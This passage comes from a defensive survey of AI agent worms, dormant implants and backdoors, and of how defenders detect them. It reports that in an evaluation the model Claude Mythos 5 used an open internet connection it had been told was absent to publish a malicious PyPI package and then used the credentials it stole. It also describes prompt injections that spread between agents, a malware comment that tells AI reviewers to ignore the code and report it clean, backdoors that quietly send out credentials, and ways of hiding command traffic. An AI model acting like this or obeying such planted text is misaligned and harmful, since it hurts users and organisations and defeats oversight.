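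The worm could also travel through several agents in a row. The researchers followed 90 chains for up to five steps. Chains that spread through skills averaged 4.8 steps, and those that used a web page averaged 4.1, because each new agent read the original text. Chains that spread through direct messages averaged only 3.0, because the models had to restate the instructions at every step, and an order from a coordinator could become a suggestion from a colleague. Unless stated otherwise, the team used Minimax-M2.5, the most compliant of the five models, so chains among less compliant models would probably be shorter.

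The researchers then adapted the worm to Hermes Agent, a separately developed framework, and reported similar infection rates. OpenClaw's optional sandbox stopped the worm completely, but it was off in the public configurations they examined.

### Carriers that seem healthy

Some infected agents spread AgentWorm without carrying out the attacker's task. Kimi-K2.5 often accepted the new entries in its file but refused to run the suspicious command after the restart. The rule to pass the worm on was separate from that command and required only sending a chat message, so the agent kept following it.

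Zhang and colleagues call these agents "asymptomatic carriers". They don't give a total, but their figures allow an estimate. With Kimi-K2.5, the agent passed the worm on in 55 per cent of trials, while all three stages succeeded in 40 per cent. If an agent had to store the worm before spreading it, then in the remaining 15 per cent of trials the agent was a carrier that never ran the task. The same calculation gives 7 to 11 per cent for the other four models.

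These carriers matter because their owners will find no damage if they look for it. The computer runs no strange programs and loses no data, and the only sign is an unusual request in a group chat. A safeguard that blocks dangerous commands can make an outbreak harder to see, because it protects the agent's own computer while the agent continues to infect other agents that have fewer restrictions.

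### Files that bring an infection back

AgentWorm depended on one file in one product. In *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (May 2026), Zha and Wang asked how common such files are and whether a worm can cross from one product to another. They wrote a program that reads an agent framework's source code and finds every stored file whose contents later reach the model. In three open-source frameworks, it found 31 files that an agent could write to and a worm could use. Zha and Wang do not name the frameworks because their makers are still working on fixes.

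The harness placed 5 of the 31 files among the startup instructions and the other 26 where the user's requests normally appear. Agents obeyed hostile text from the second group more often, though the study gives no rates. The researchers suggest that models take text in that position for a direct order. That text also comes immediately before the model's answer, and models tend to give recent text more weight.

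The most useful files for a worm were task lists, which many agents wake at regular intervals to check. If a hostile message causes an agent to add a note to its list, the note remains after the session ends, even if the original message disappears. At the next scheduled check, the harness passes the list to the model, which acts on the note. If the agent also reports to a shared chat, other agents read the report and may copy the note into their own lists.

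Zha and Wang describe this pattern as a sequence of three events:

W(f) ≺ R(f) ≺ A

W(f) is when an agent writes hostile content to a file f, R(f) is when the harness later shows that file to the model, and A is a risky action such as sending a message or changing a setting. The symbol ≺ means "happens before". Each event is normal and permitted, and only their order makes them dangerous. Conventional security focuses on who may change a file, but a model can also lose control of its behaviour by reading one, so the researchers argue that reading can be the more dangerous operation.

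In each of the three frameworks, a single message infected a chain of three agents without human help. In a fourth chain, the unchanged worm spread between different frameworks. To prepare the text to spread, the researchers had one language model write it, a second summarise and rephrase it, and a third judge whether it would still work. In another test, an infected agent with few permissions passed the instructions to one that could run programs, which carried them out. The attacker could thus reach a well-protected agent through a less important one that the protected agent trusted.

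The study's data are more limited than AgentWorm's. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash complied in every test, but the researchers do not report how many tests they ran. Both models were also well behind the leading ones by May 2026. The researchers suggest that a worm could infect all the agents within its reach in minutes if the scheduled checks are frequent, but they publish no measured times.

### A worm that breaks into machines

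*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, June 2026) describes a different kind of AI worm, built as an experiment. It spreads by breaking into computers, whether or not they run an AI assistant. The attacker's own language model plans the break-ins, so the victims are not infected assistants in the sense used here, but the experiment shows what a worm can do without having to persuade anyone's assistant.

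Earlier computer worms carried a fixed set of methods, and owners could stop them by repairing the flaws those methods exploited. This worm examines each machine it finds, looks for a weakness, writes an attack for it, and tries something else if that fails. Once it controls a machine, it installs a copy of itself, which looks for further targets. It runs on a free model published in 2025 that fits on a single graphics processor, and it can use processors on the machines it has taken over, so there is no account that an AI company could close to stop it.

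The researchers released the worm on a closed network of 33 virtual machines that imitated a company's servers, workstations and connected devices. They ran the experiment 15 times, for seven days each. On average, the worm correctly identified the weaknesses of 31.3 machines, gained full control of 23.1 and copied itself to 20.4, or 62 per cent of the network. In the longest chains, the copies reached the seventh generation. The paper also reports that the worm took over 73.8 per cent of the network, but 23.1 out of 33 is 70 per cent. The higher figure matches 23.1 as a share of the 31.3 machines whose weaknesses the worm had identified.

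Only 44 per cent of attempts to take control of a machine succeeded, and two-thirds of the failures came from faulty attack code rather than a poor choice of method. Several copies of the worm could each try a difficult target until one got in, which made up for the low success rate. Once in control of a machine, the worm installed a working copy of itself 88 per cent of the time, using tools that the researchers had written for the purpose.

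The worm could also use flaws that became public after its model finished training. On three machines with flaws disclosed in April and May 2026, it read the published descriptions and gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. Companies often take weeks or months to install fixes, but a worm like this could begin using a new flaw within days.

Guan and colleagues left out features for hiding the worm and withheld important parts of its design. They isolated it using controls outside the virtual machines, which was sensible because the worm sometimes rewrote its own code when an attempt failed.

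### The test networks and the real internet

All these experiments took place in closed environments, and each left out something that a worm would meet outside.

| Experiment | Test network | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|
| *Here Comes The AI Worm* | Purpose-built email assistants with archived mail | A public email assistant with its provider's own filters |
| Zhang and colleagues | Several copies of OpenClaw on one physical computer, linked by simulated chat | Real chat services, independent owners, and a first victim that the worm had to infect without a script |
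| Zha and Wang | Three agent frameworks with the researchers' own accounts and agents | Outside users and agents set up by other people |
| Guan and colleagues | 33 virtual machines, each with at least one known weakness | Well-secured machines, antivirus software, active defenders and a connection to the internet |

Most of what the tests left out would have slowed the worms down. A chat service can block an account that sends the same message to every newcomer, and an owner may wonder why an agent keeps asking others to edit their files. Every machine in the adaptive worm's network was vulnerable in some way, so the worm never had to search for rare targets among well-protected machines. The main propagation tests also used a shared pool of graphics processors, which may have let the worm spread faster than it could have with stolen ones. In separate tests, the worm set up its own model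 on a captured processor in 69 per cent of 32 attempts.

The large number of agents in use, by contrast, makes it easier for a worm to spread. OpenClaw alone had more than 40,000 active installations in April 2026, while the longest AgentWorm chain the researchers could observe was five steps. A worm that starts among thousands of agents can fail in most places and still reach a group that passes it on. However, none of the worms that spread through text encountered Opus 5 or GPT-5.6. The low injection rates for those models suggest that they would be harder to infect, although the 2.0 per cent for Opus 5 is the rate after 15 attempts, and infected agents could make many more.

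## How one compromise reaches many countries

Attackers can reach assistants in many countries without a worm, which has to succeed at every step as it passes from one assistant to the next. Matsuoka describes three routes to a large population. A widely used release can already contain the implant when people install it. An attacker can poison shared memory or settings after clean assistants are in use. Infected agents can also copy the implant to other agents, and only this route needs a worm. A fourth route, through a company that holds credentials for many customers, does not require infecting anyone's assistant.

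### A poisoned release

A package registry sends the same file to a laptop in Poland and a build server in Brazil. The number of installations exposed to a poisoned release therefore depends on how often people install the software and how long the release stays available:

exposed installs = installation rate × hours available

Suppose a package used by coding assistants has 60,000 installs a day, and a malicious version stays up for three hours. At 2,500 installs an hour, 7,500 installs are exposed. If the registry had removed the package after 30 minutes, 1,250 would have been exposed.

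The same formula gives rough figures for real cases. Tensorlake's kit averages about 12,000 downloads a week, or about 13 in the 11 minutes before researchers detected the malicious version. Thoughtworks estimated that the poisoned extension on Cursor's marketplace affected up to 5,000 users in the roughly 11 hours it was available, an average of up to about 450 an hour.

The number of exposed installs can differ from the number of victims. A build server may reinstall a package for every job, so one company can account for hundreds of installs. Companies that stay on a fixed version don't receive the new one. But a company's private cache can keep supplying a bad version after the registry has removed it.

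A daily average also doesn't show the time of day. The malicious TanStack packages began appearing at 19:20 UTC, which was mid-afternoon in New York and before dawn in Tokyo. More of the developers installing packages by hand then were probably in the Americas than in Asia, although build servers run at all hours.

If the implant is dormant, its trigger has to reach the same machines later. Matsuoka treats this as a separate condition, because an implant on a million computers will activate on only ten if the trigger reaches only ten. A trigger phrase sent by email has to arrive in each mailbox, but nothing has to be delivered if the trigger is a date.

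### Fifteen installations within an hour

An accident in 2026 showed how quickly automatic systems pick up a new package. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a test in which the model Claude Mythos 5 had to break into a fictional company and find hidden information. The prompt told the model that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. In the company's documents, the model found instructions for new developers to install a Python package that did not exist. It registered an account on the real PyPI and published a malicious package under that name, so that the company's simulated systems would install it.

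PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour. By then, 15 real systems had installed and run it. One was a security company's malware scanner. The code sent the scanner's credentials to the model, which used them to get into the company's live database.

Anthropic's July account did not identify the owners of the other 14 systems. In September, after a longer investigation, Anthropic said it believed all 15 belonged to security vendors, which install new packages in isolated environments to check them. The package had no existing users and nobody had advertised it, so the 15 installations reflect the automatic scanning that any new package gets. They don't show how quickly ordinary developers or their agents would install a popular one.

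Matsuoka, writing before the September correction, treats the case as a small-scale example of a malicious program spreading through a trusted public channel. The correction weakens that interpretation because the systems that ran the package were scanning for malware. But one of them still leaked working credentials, which shows that automatic installation can be dangerous even for a company that expects hostile code.

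### Shared memory and settings

Matsuoka points out that a single false record can reach a whole organisation if its assistants share a memory store, synchronise their profiles, or rely on software that summarises records for all of them. For example, an assistant in a company's Madrid office might read a hostile document and save false bank details for a supplier. If the company's offices share one memory, an assistant in Singapore could retrieve those details when someone there pays the supplier.

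This route leaves the software unchanged, so comparing the installed version with the official one would not detect it. It normally affects only the organisation that owns the store. In a multinational company, one record can still reach staff in dozens of countries, and it could reach more people through a memory service that failed to keep its many corporate customers' records apart. Matsuoka found no destructive outbreak in a memory service in actual use.

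Settings also spread through shared code repositories. If an attacker adds a start-up entry to a project, as the package worms did, contributors in any country receive it when they next download the project.

### The Salesloft Drift thefts

Drift is an AI chat product that companies use to deal with customers. According to The Record, the sales-software company Salesloft bought Drift in 2024, and companies that use it typically connect it to their records in Salesforce, a large cloud service for managing sales. The connection uses OAuth tokens, which let one online service use another without a password. Drift held these tokens, so anyone who stole them from it could enter many companies' accounts.

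The Hacker News (2025), citing Salesloft and investigators at Mandiant, reports that an attacker had access to Salesloft's GitHub account from March to June 2025. The attacker downloaded code, added a guest user and looked around the Salesloft and Drift systems. The attacker then got into Drift's environment on Amazon's cloud and took customers' tokens.

*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Google's account of the campaign, reports that the thefts from Salesforce lasted from 8 August until at least 18 August. The attacker exported large amounts of customer data, then searched it for passwords and keys to other systems, including Amazon's cloud and the data-storage service Snowflake. One program in the access records was named "Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher", which suggests that the attacker had automated the theft across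 organisations. The attacker later deleted the query jobs, but the logs remained.

On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens. Salesloft first indicated that customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce were safe. On 28 August, Google confirmed that the attacker had also read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts connected to Drift. It advised customers to treat every token stored with Drift as potentially stolen.

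CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree* reports that the attacks affected hundreds of customers over ten days. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. By September, 22 companies had confirmed that the breach affected them.

The attacker used the access that customers had given Drift, so this was not an infection of AI assistants. None of these accounts describes malware on a customer's computer or a hidden instruction to Drift's language model. But assistants need the same kind of access to be useful. A provider that connects them to customers' mail, files and sales records collects tokens for all of those services, and a thief who gets the tokens can reach the data without manipulating a model.

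### Copying between two groups of agents

Infected agents can also keep an outbreak going by themselves, depending on how many others each one infects before someone removes it. Matsuoka explains this with a group N of networked agents, which can write to shared stores or send messages, and a group S of more isolated agents, which still use some of what N produces.

| One infected agent in | Infects this many in N | Infects this many in S |
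|---|---|---|
| N | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| S | 0.55 | 0.45 |

These are averages, and Matsuoka made them up to illustrate the method. Nobody measured them in real systems.

Either group alone would be safe. If 100 agents in N were infected and could infect only their own group, they would infect 75 more, those would infect about 56, and the outbreak would fade. In S it would fade faster. But the groups also infect each other. The original 100 agents infect 75 in N and 40 in S, and in the next round these produce:

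- in N: 75 × 0.75 + 40 × 0.55 = 78.25
- in S: 75 × 0.40 + 40 × 0.45 = 48

The number of new infections therefore goes from 100 to 115, then to about 126 and 138. After a few rounds, both groups grow by nearly the same factor each time. To find this factor, r, call the four values in the table a and b (top row) and c and d (bottom row). Then r is the larger solution of

(r − a)(r − d) = bc

With Matsuoka's values this becomes r² − 1.20r + 0.1175 = 0, so

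r = (1.20 + √0.97) / 2 ≈ 1.092

New infections grow by about 9 per cent a round and double roughly every eight rounds.

There is a quicker test for whether an outbreak will grow. When a and d are both below one, it grows if

bc > (1 − a)(1 − d)

Here, bc is 0.40 × 0.55 = 0.22, and the right-hand side is 0.25 × 0.55 = 0.1375, so the outbreak grows.

The test works because it follows the infection from N to S and back. One infection in N starts a chain that averages 1 / (1 − 0.75) = 4 agents within N, including the first. Each of these infects an average of 0.40 agents in S, for a total of 1.6. Each of those starts a chain of about 1.82 agents within S, for a total of 2.9, and these infect 1.6 new agents in N. One infection in N has become 1.6, and the cycle repeats. If the round trip produced less than one new infection on average, the outbreak would die out.

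Defenders can therefore stop the growth by weakening the link between the groups. With these values, reducing b from 0.40 to below 0.25 would be enough, even if nothing changed inside either group. Matsuoka also gives lower values for a system with isolated messages, protected settings and faster removal. Those values produce a growth factor of 0.381.

The calculation describes only the early stage of an outbreak, because it assumes that many agents are still uninfected. It also assumes that infections happen independently, but real agents often share models and credentials and may fail together. A small outbreak can also die out by chance, even when r is above one.

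A poisoned release is harmful even when the factor is below one, because it infects many agents directly. If it infected 7,500 agents directly and each infected agent passed the infection to 0.5 others on average, the total would reach 15,000 before the outbreak ended.

### What slows an infection between countries

The two groups could also be assistants in two countries, with b and c as the infections that cross the border. Matsuoka treats each value in the table as the product of five factors: how often agents are in contact, how long an infected agent stays active, and the chances that the message arrives, works and leaves a lasting infection. For instance, an agent that contacts five others a day for two days, with chances of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.75, infects 5 × 2 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.75 others on average. Halving any one factor halves the result, so a border slows the infection only if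 it lowers at least one of the factors.

The most obvious obstacle to spread is that people use assistants from different vendors, and an instruction that works on one may fail on another. AgentWorm's success rate ranged from 40 to 84 per cent across five models within a single framework. Zha and Wang's worm passed between frameworks, but only in one laboratory chain. Matsuoka lists compatibility across vendors and organisations as unmeasured, so nobody knows how much protection this variety gives, though it gives none where people in different countries use the same assistant.

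Language probably restricts triggers more than it restricts the spread of software. A poisoned package installs regardless of the user's language, but an implant triggered by two English technical terms may stay dormant if the user writes in Portuguese. Matsuoka also includes linguistic and geographic context among the possible triggers, so attackers could spread an implant everywhere but activate it in only one country. Matsuoka recommends testing triggers in several languages but reports no results from such tests.

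A company that updates once a week will often avoid installing a malicious release that was available for three hours, but it also stays exposed for longer to flaws that the maker has already fixed.

Restricting an agent's permissions limits damage more reliably than it limits spread, because an infected agent with few permissions can still infect one with more permissions in another country.

Variety offers less protection against an adaptive worm like the one Guan and colleagues built. Nicolas Papernot, who led that work, explains in The Standard's *Why AI makes computer worms harder to stop* that defenders have to anticipate every weakness a device might have, including reused passwords and badly configured databases. He also stresses that a person still has to launch the worm.

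ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Warns Of AI 'Worms' Spreading Across Smart Gadgets* (2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers estimate small AI models may be only months away from spreading as worms, copying themselves between internet-connected household devices. The researchers separately calculated how far such a worm could spread, based on Kimwolf, a network of hijacked devices that had more than two million members at its peak, mostly cheap Android TV boxes. The worm would probably need days to make each copy. The researchers call their figures for its speed and reach rough because they are based on one type of device and one past network. An outside computer scientist noted that nobody had independently verified the work.

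### Victims by country

Investigators can count the affected countries most easily when attackers break into organisations one at a time. Axios' *Hackers breach 37 countries in ongoing espionage campaign* describes a group that compromised at least 70 organisations in 37 countries in a year, according to the security firm Palo Alto Networks. The victims included Brazil's Ministry of Mines and Energy and the Czech parliament and army. The group relied on conventional methods, phishing emails and known software flaws, rather than infected AI assistants.

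The Business Times' *AI agents targeted 1,200 websites and compromised more than 100* describes a campaign in which a hacker's own AI agents attacked online shops in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan. It does not give the number of victims in each country.

The published figures for infected assistants don't show how many countries were affected. Those for Mini Shai-Hulud and ClawHavoc are counts of packages, versions or skills, and Google's account of Salesloft Drift does not break down the affected organisations by country. Download records would help only partly, because a build server in an Irish data centre may belong to a company in Kenya. The evidence that these attacks crossed borders comes mainly from how the software was distributed, so it supports a claim of worldwide exposure but not a count of countries with victims.

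### No complete campaign so far

According to Matsuoka, a dormant implant can cause coordinated harm only if six conditions hold together. The implant must be present, survive until the attacker needs it, and receive its trigger. The infected agents must have permission to act and be able to reach something valuable, and the defenders must fail to contain the damage or recover from it in time. The attacker also needs at least one route to a large population. Matsuoka reviewed the public evidence up to 5 August 2026 and found no case that met all of these conditions.

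The closest later case is a malicious agent that the security firm Symantec named Skynet. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* explains that Symantec set up a decoy AI system to attract attackers. Skynet sent the decoy its full instructions, so the researchers could see how it worked. The agent searched the internet for exposed AI systems, persuaded their models that stealing credentials was routine development work, and used them to find more systems. It also installed software that generates cryptocurrency at the victim's expense. The instructions allowed up to 100,000 steps without human approval.

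Skynet was designed to make victims' AI systems recruit others, as a worm spreading among assistants would, but it used them immediately instead of leaving a dormant rule for later. Symantec's decoy received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of internet addresses, but Symantec did not report how many systems Skynet had taken over.

| Case | Route to many systems | What was missing |
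|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q, July 2025 | Official release | The destructive instruction failed because of a syntax error |
| Salesloft Drift, August 2025 | Tokens held by one provider | No implant in an assistant |
| Shai-Hulud, November 2025 | Package worm | Files were to be wiped only if theft and spreading failed, not on a common trigger |
| SANDWORM_MODE, February 2026 | Package worm | No known coordinated harm through the assistants |
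| Skynet, summer 2026 | Search for exposed AI systems | No dormant phase and no count of victims |

No publicly known case up to late October 2026 includes every step of the chain. TrojanPony, which researchers reported in November, doesn't either, because its skills installed a password stealer and did not wait for a common signal.

Real attacks and laboratory tests have shown most of the individual steps, but Matsuoka warns against treating these separate results as a single event. A trigger that works 95 per cent of the time in one experiment may work less often after the implant has passed through a different harness, a software update and a new model. The lack of a known case also does not rule out a campaign, since one still waiting for its trigger would not yet have caused damage for investigators to find.

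## Detecting a hidden infection

Defenders can search for an implant while it is dormant, or watch what the assistant does once the trigger arrives. Each defender sees only part of the evidence. A package registry can inspect a release before anyone installs it, a company can record changes on its own computers, and an AI provider can compare activity across many customers.

| Where defenders look | What can reveal an infection | What this view misses |
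|---|---|---|
| Packages and models before installation | Known malware, odd publishing behaviour, signs of a trigger in the weights | Instructions that read like normal guidance; anything fetched or changed later |
| Settings and memory | New start-up entries, unknown MCP servers, records from strange sources | Infections older than the monitoring; false records that read like ordinary notes |
| The agent's tool calls | Actions that the user's request does not explain | Programs that start without the model; harmful use of normal tools |
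| Network traffic | Unfamiliar destinations, contact at regular intervals | Orders sent through permitted services; data that leaves from a provider's servers |
| Many users together | The same change or message in unconnected places | Attacks on a few chosen victims; implants that have not yet acted |

### Checks before installation

The simplest check compares a file's hash with the hashes of known malware. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents. Identical files have the same hash, but changing a single byte produces a different one.

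In July 2026, npm began scanning new releases for malware before anyone could install them. *Is Shai-Hulud back?* (Woollacott, 2026) explains that npm holds each package for 5 to 15 minutes while an automated system checks it. In early September, the security firm Aikido found four packages that had passed this check, all published within an hour. They carried the worm from the AntV attack in May, with the same hash, which had been public for months. Several security firms had also described the worm in detail.

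Corgea's *Shai-Hulud npm resurfaced four packages September 2026* (2026) points out that an exact copy of known malware is the easiest case for a scanner, so defenders should expect slightly altered versions to get through as well. Four packages are too few to show how often npm's scan fails, but they do show that a coding agent cannot treat a package as safe just because the registry has scanned it. A later scan on the user's machine may not help either, because the worm runs during installation, as Shah notes in *Mini Shai-Hulud strikes again*.

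Defenders can also watch how someone publishes a package. In June 2026, attackers uploaded six malicious Python packages in under a minute. According to Endor Labs' *Shai-Hulud "Hades" Wave Hits Six PyPI Bioinformatics Packages via Stolen Tokens*, they used the JavaScript program Bun, while Python developers normally publish with Python's own tools. The firm says it quarantined all six within 30 minutes. Defenders can notice this mismatch even when they can't read the disguised code, but attackers can avoid it by using the usual tools. Zscaler's *Shai-Hulud Campaign Evolution* suggests looking for releases at unusual hours, many versions at once, and accounts that have never published before. Such checks matter most when attackers publish from inside a project's own build system, as they did at TanStack, because the signatures on those packages are valid.

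Running a package in a sandbox can expose malicious code that looks harmless when read, but only if the code acts during the test. SANDWORM_MODE waited at least 48 hours before starting its second stage, and the SolarWinds backdoor waited 12 days or more. A tester can defeat a simple delay by setting the sandbox's clock forward, but that doesn't help if the implant waits for a particular tool or topic of conversation. If a malicious skill contains only text, there is no program to run, so the tester must give the skill to an agent along with a realistic task.

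### Malware that addresses the AI scanner

Registries and security firms receive far more new code than people can read, so many now have a language model check it first. The six Python packages were part of a wave of attacks called Hades, in which the attackers wrote some of the malware's text for such a model to read. The main file began with a long comment, which a computer skips when it runs the program but a language model reads along with the code.

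StepSecurity found that the comment contained a prompt injection telling any AI reviewer to ignore the disguised code below it, classify the package as verified and clean, and write a favourable report. The comment also contained text about biological and nuclear weapons. According to SC Media's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hades variant affects 23 PyPI package versions*, researchers at the security firm Socket think the attackers wanted the model to refuse to analyse the file. A refusal helps an attacker if the scanning system treats a file with no findings as safe.

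The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026), quotes an analysis which concludes that conventional methods still work on the file despite the trick. These include searching for known patterns, measuring how scrambled the text looks, and watching what the program does. The attack threatens systems that pass the start of a file to a language model without marking it as untrusted. Neither StepSecurity nor Zscaler names a scanner that the comment fooled.

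Zscaler recommends keeping the code under review strictly separate from the scanner's instructions, and sending any file the model refuses to analyse for closer inspection. The second is easier to apply reliably, because models cannot always distinguish instructions from data. A comment addressed to AI reviewers is also a warning sign, since legitimate packages rarely need one.

### Searching a model for its trigger

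Scanning model weights is harder than scanning packages because the weights contain no readable rule. In *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (February 2026), Microsoft announced a method meant to recover the trigger from the model itself. Particle.news' *Microsoft Releases Scanner to Detect Backdoored Open-Weight LLMs* describes the three signs the method uses.

Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor, and can be made to repeat parts of them. The scanner extracts this text and searches it for possible triggers. When a model receives a trigger, its attention, the mechanism that relates the words of a prompt to one another, forms an unusual pattern, and its possible answers narrow sharply. The scanner ranks the candidates by these signs, without any further training of the model. Part of a trigger, or a rough version of it, often works too,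 so the scanner can find the backdoor without recovering the exact phrase.

Microsoft tested models with about 270 million to 14 billion parameters. Matsuoka reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 poisoned models, or 88 per cent, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. But with only 13 clean models, a scanner that wrongly flags one in five would still have about a 5 per cent chance of raising no false alarms. A false-alarm rate that high would be a serious problem for a library with many thousands of models.

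The method needs access to the weights, so customers cannot use it on a model they reach only through a provider's service. It also works better on some backdoors than others. The narrowing of the answers should be easy to see if a trigger always produces the same sentence, but the answers may remain varied if the trigger makes a coding agent introduce a different subtle flaw each time.

A search can find signs of a backdoor without finding its exact trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) ranks groups of prompts by how closely they seem related to a hidden behaviour. In a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, whose trigger was a fixed marker word, the method ranked similar words highest, but none of them activated the backdoor. In another model, the trigger was a passage from Shakespeare around the user's request. The method suggested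 role-play in old-fashioned language, which was close but did not activate the backdoor either. A buyer could reasonably reject either model on this evidence, but an investigator would still not know exactly what activates it. Letting a model write freely and checking the text for signs of a backdoor is much less effective. In the same study, only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the backdoor.

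*LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) examined the internal activity of two models, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, that switched from English to French or German after a trigger, a fixed sequence of words. A tool called a sparse autoencoder broke this activity into simpler features, some of which separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly. These features could therefore help detect a trigger, but switching them off rarely stopped the change of language. The researchers also knew the triggers in advance and compared prompts with and without them, which a defender facing an unknown backdoor can't do.

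Researchers have not settled what such methods can detect. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) claims in its title that a trigger can be read from the weights of a model altered by fine-tuning. It cites a paper from the same year by Choudhary and colleagues on backdoors in model parameters that they call undetectable.

### Changes to settings and memory

After installation, defenders can compare an assistant's settings with an approved copy. This works well because settings rarely change and most of the dangerous changes are specific, such as a new start-up command, an unknown MCP server or a different address for the model provider.

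Package scanners do not detect malicious files added directly to a code repository. On 5 June 2026, attackers used a contributor's stolen account to add four files to a Microsoft project on GitHub. Zscaler reports that the files targeted Claude Code, Cursor, VS Code and Gemini, and took effect when a developer opened the project or started the assistant. No package was involved, so registry scans and provenance checks had nothing to examine, and developers usually assume such files only set preferences. GitHub disabled 73 Microsoft repositories in response. StepSecurity reports that the Hades malware searched for the rule files and settings of 14 AI tools, so a defender who monitors only one assistant can miss changes to the others.

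Some infections change files outside the assistant. The malicious LiteLLM release of March 2026 put a small file in a folder that Python reads every time it starts, so any Python program on the machine ran the malware. Zscaler notes that this kind of file survives reinstalling the package. A list of installed packages would look normal after the reinstall.

A project's current state can also mislead an investigator. When Hades had the right kind of stolen token, it added an automatic job to a GitHub project, deleted the job's file in the next change, and then ran the earlier version to collect the project's secrets. It then removed the record of the run and the branch it had used. The job's file had a name similar to that of a common security check, and its title referred to Microsoft's Copilot. Anyone who opened the project afterwards would have found nothing, so defenders need a log of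 every change, stored where the compromised account cannot delete it.

An assistant's memory is harder to monitor because it is supposed to change, so an alert for every new record would be useless. A filter that looks for instructions would also miss false records like those in the MemMorph experiment, which contained none. It would be more useful to log which document, message or web page the assistant was reading when it saved each record. A supplier's new bank details, for example, are suspicious if they came from an unrelated web page, even if they sound reasonable. Such a log helps less when the attacker controls a source that the company has good reason to trust.

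### Tool calls that the answer leaves out

An infected assistant's tool calls can reveal what it is doing even if its answer doesn't. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) describes SilentCall, an experiment by Pallakonda and colleagues in which agents worked normally until the computer's date reached a chosen year. From then on, whenever they made a legitimate tool call, they added a second that sent out credentials. They did this in at least 99.6 per cent of triggered requests and never told the user. Standard safety tests did not detect the backdoor.

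A program that monitored tool calls as they happened could easily detect the extra call. Pallakonda and colleagues also found that they could catch the backdoor by making the model's output more random during testing, so that unlikely behaviour appeared more often, and by examining the statistical distribution of the model's weights.

A monitor has to decide whether each tool call follows from what the user asked for. If the office worker wants her invoices totalled, reading her mail is part of the task, but sending a message to an unknown address is not. The judgement is harder when the attacker uses a tool that the task requires. The malicious email skill described earlier added a hidden recipient to messages the user wanted to send, so a log that recorded only "sent email" would not show the theft. The monitor also needs to see the recipients and content, so it must handle confidential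 material.

Even a complete log of tool calls doesn't record malware launched by a start-up entry, because the model makes no call to launch it. A suspicious call also doesn't show where the implant is.

### Orders hidden in permitted traffic

A company can try to detect an infected machine when the machine contacts the attacker. Attackers respond by sending commands through services the company already allows. They used email and file-sharing services for this before AI services existed.

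In July 2025, Microsoft's incident responders found such a channel while investigating a break-in. The intruders had been inside the network for several months, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Assistants API Exploited in 'SesameOp' Backdoor*. Microsoft's *SesameOp novel backdoor uses OpenAI Assistants API for command and control* (2025) explains that the attackers stored commands in an OpenAI service meant for developers who build assistants, and the malware fetched and ran them. The victim's own AI assistants played no part. The malware's connections went to OpenAI, whose services many employees use every day.

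Malware that uses a channel like this needs a key to the service, so the provider can cut it off by cancelling the key or closing the account. Check Point Research's *AI in the Middle* (2026) showed how attackers could avoid this weakness by using Microsoft's Copilot and xAI's Grok, two public chat assistants that did not require an account at the time.

The researchers wrote a test program for a machine an attacker had already infected. The program opened a hidden browser window, went to the assistant's website and asked it to summarize a page the researchers controlled. The page's address contained information about the infected machine, so the assistant delivered that information by fetching the page. The assistant included a command from the page in its summary, and the program read the command and carried it out. Some safeguards blocked obviously sensitive data, but encoding the data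 got past them.

In Check Point's demonstration, the infected machine sent its traffic to Microsoft or xAI, and those companies' servers fetched the page from the researchers' server. Because the machine never contacted that server itself, a firewall that blocked the attacker's address would have no effect. Check Point reported the method to both companies. It did not find the method in use, but the basic requirement, an assistant that fetches web pages for anonymous visitors, is not unusual.

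Package worms have used related disguises. Samples from an attack in early June 2026 were configured to send traffic to an address on Anthropic's domain. Zscaler found that the address does not exist and concluded that the attackers meant it as camouflage, while the real orders and stolen data went elsewhere. Anthropic's systems were not compromised. Hades left its orders in public activity on GitHub. One of its background programs searched GitHub every hour for a marker word, then followed the link stored with it if the attacker's digital signature was valid. The signature also prevented defenders from shutting down the malware with a forged order.

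Defenders can learn more from which program makes a connection, and when, than from a list of approved websites, which does not separate such traffic from normal work. Suspicious signs include an accounting server opening a chat assistant in an invisible window, or searches of GitHub for the same word every hour through the night. Checking the full address would expose the invented Anthropic page, but encryption normally hides everything after the site's name from anyone who watches only the network. Monitoring software on the machine itself can see more. Neither kind of monitoring covers an agent that runs on its provider's servers, as in the ShadowLeak attack.

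### Why most alerts can be false

Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms if infections are rare. For example, the detector that the Morris II researchers built for their email worm caught every worm message in their data, but it also wrongly flagged 1.5 per cent of harmless ones.

Suppose that a company's assistants handle a million messages and 10 of them carry a worm. The detector catches all 10. It also flags 1.5 per cent of the other 999,990, which is about 15,000 harmless messages. Only 10 of roughly 15,010 alerts are real, or one in about 1,500. In general, with t as the true-positive rate, f as the false-positive rate and p as the share of messages that are infected:

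share of alerts that are real = tp / (tp + f(1 − p))

Here the detector catches every infected message (t = 1) and wrongly flags 1.5 per cent of clean ones (f = 0.015), and one message in 100,000 is infected (p = 0.00001), so only about 0.07 per cent of its alerts are right. If one message in ten carried the worm, the same detector would be right in 88 per cent of its alerts. Laboratory tests often contain a large share of attacks, so a detector can look much more useful there than it will be in an office.

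For half of the alerts to be real at the original infection rate, the detector could wrongly flag only about one harmless message in 100,000, which is 1,500 times lower than the false-positive rate of 0.015. The perfect true-positive rate also calls for some caution, because a detector that catches 99 per cent of worms would catch every worm in about one test in 20 if each test contained 300.

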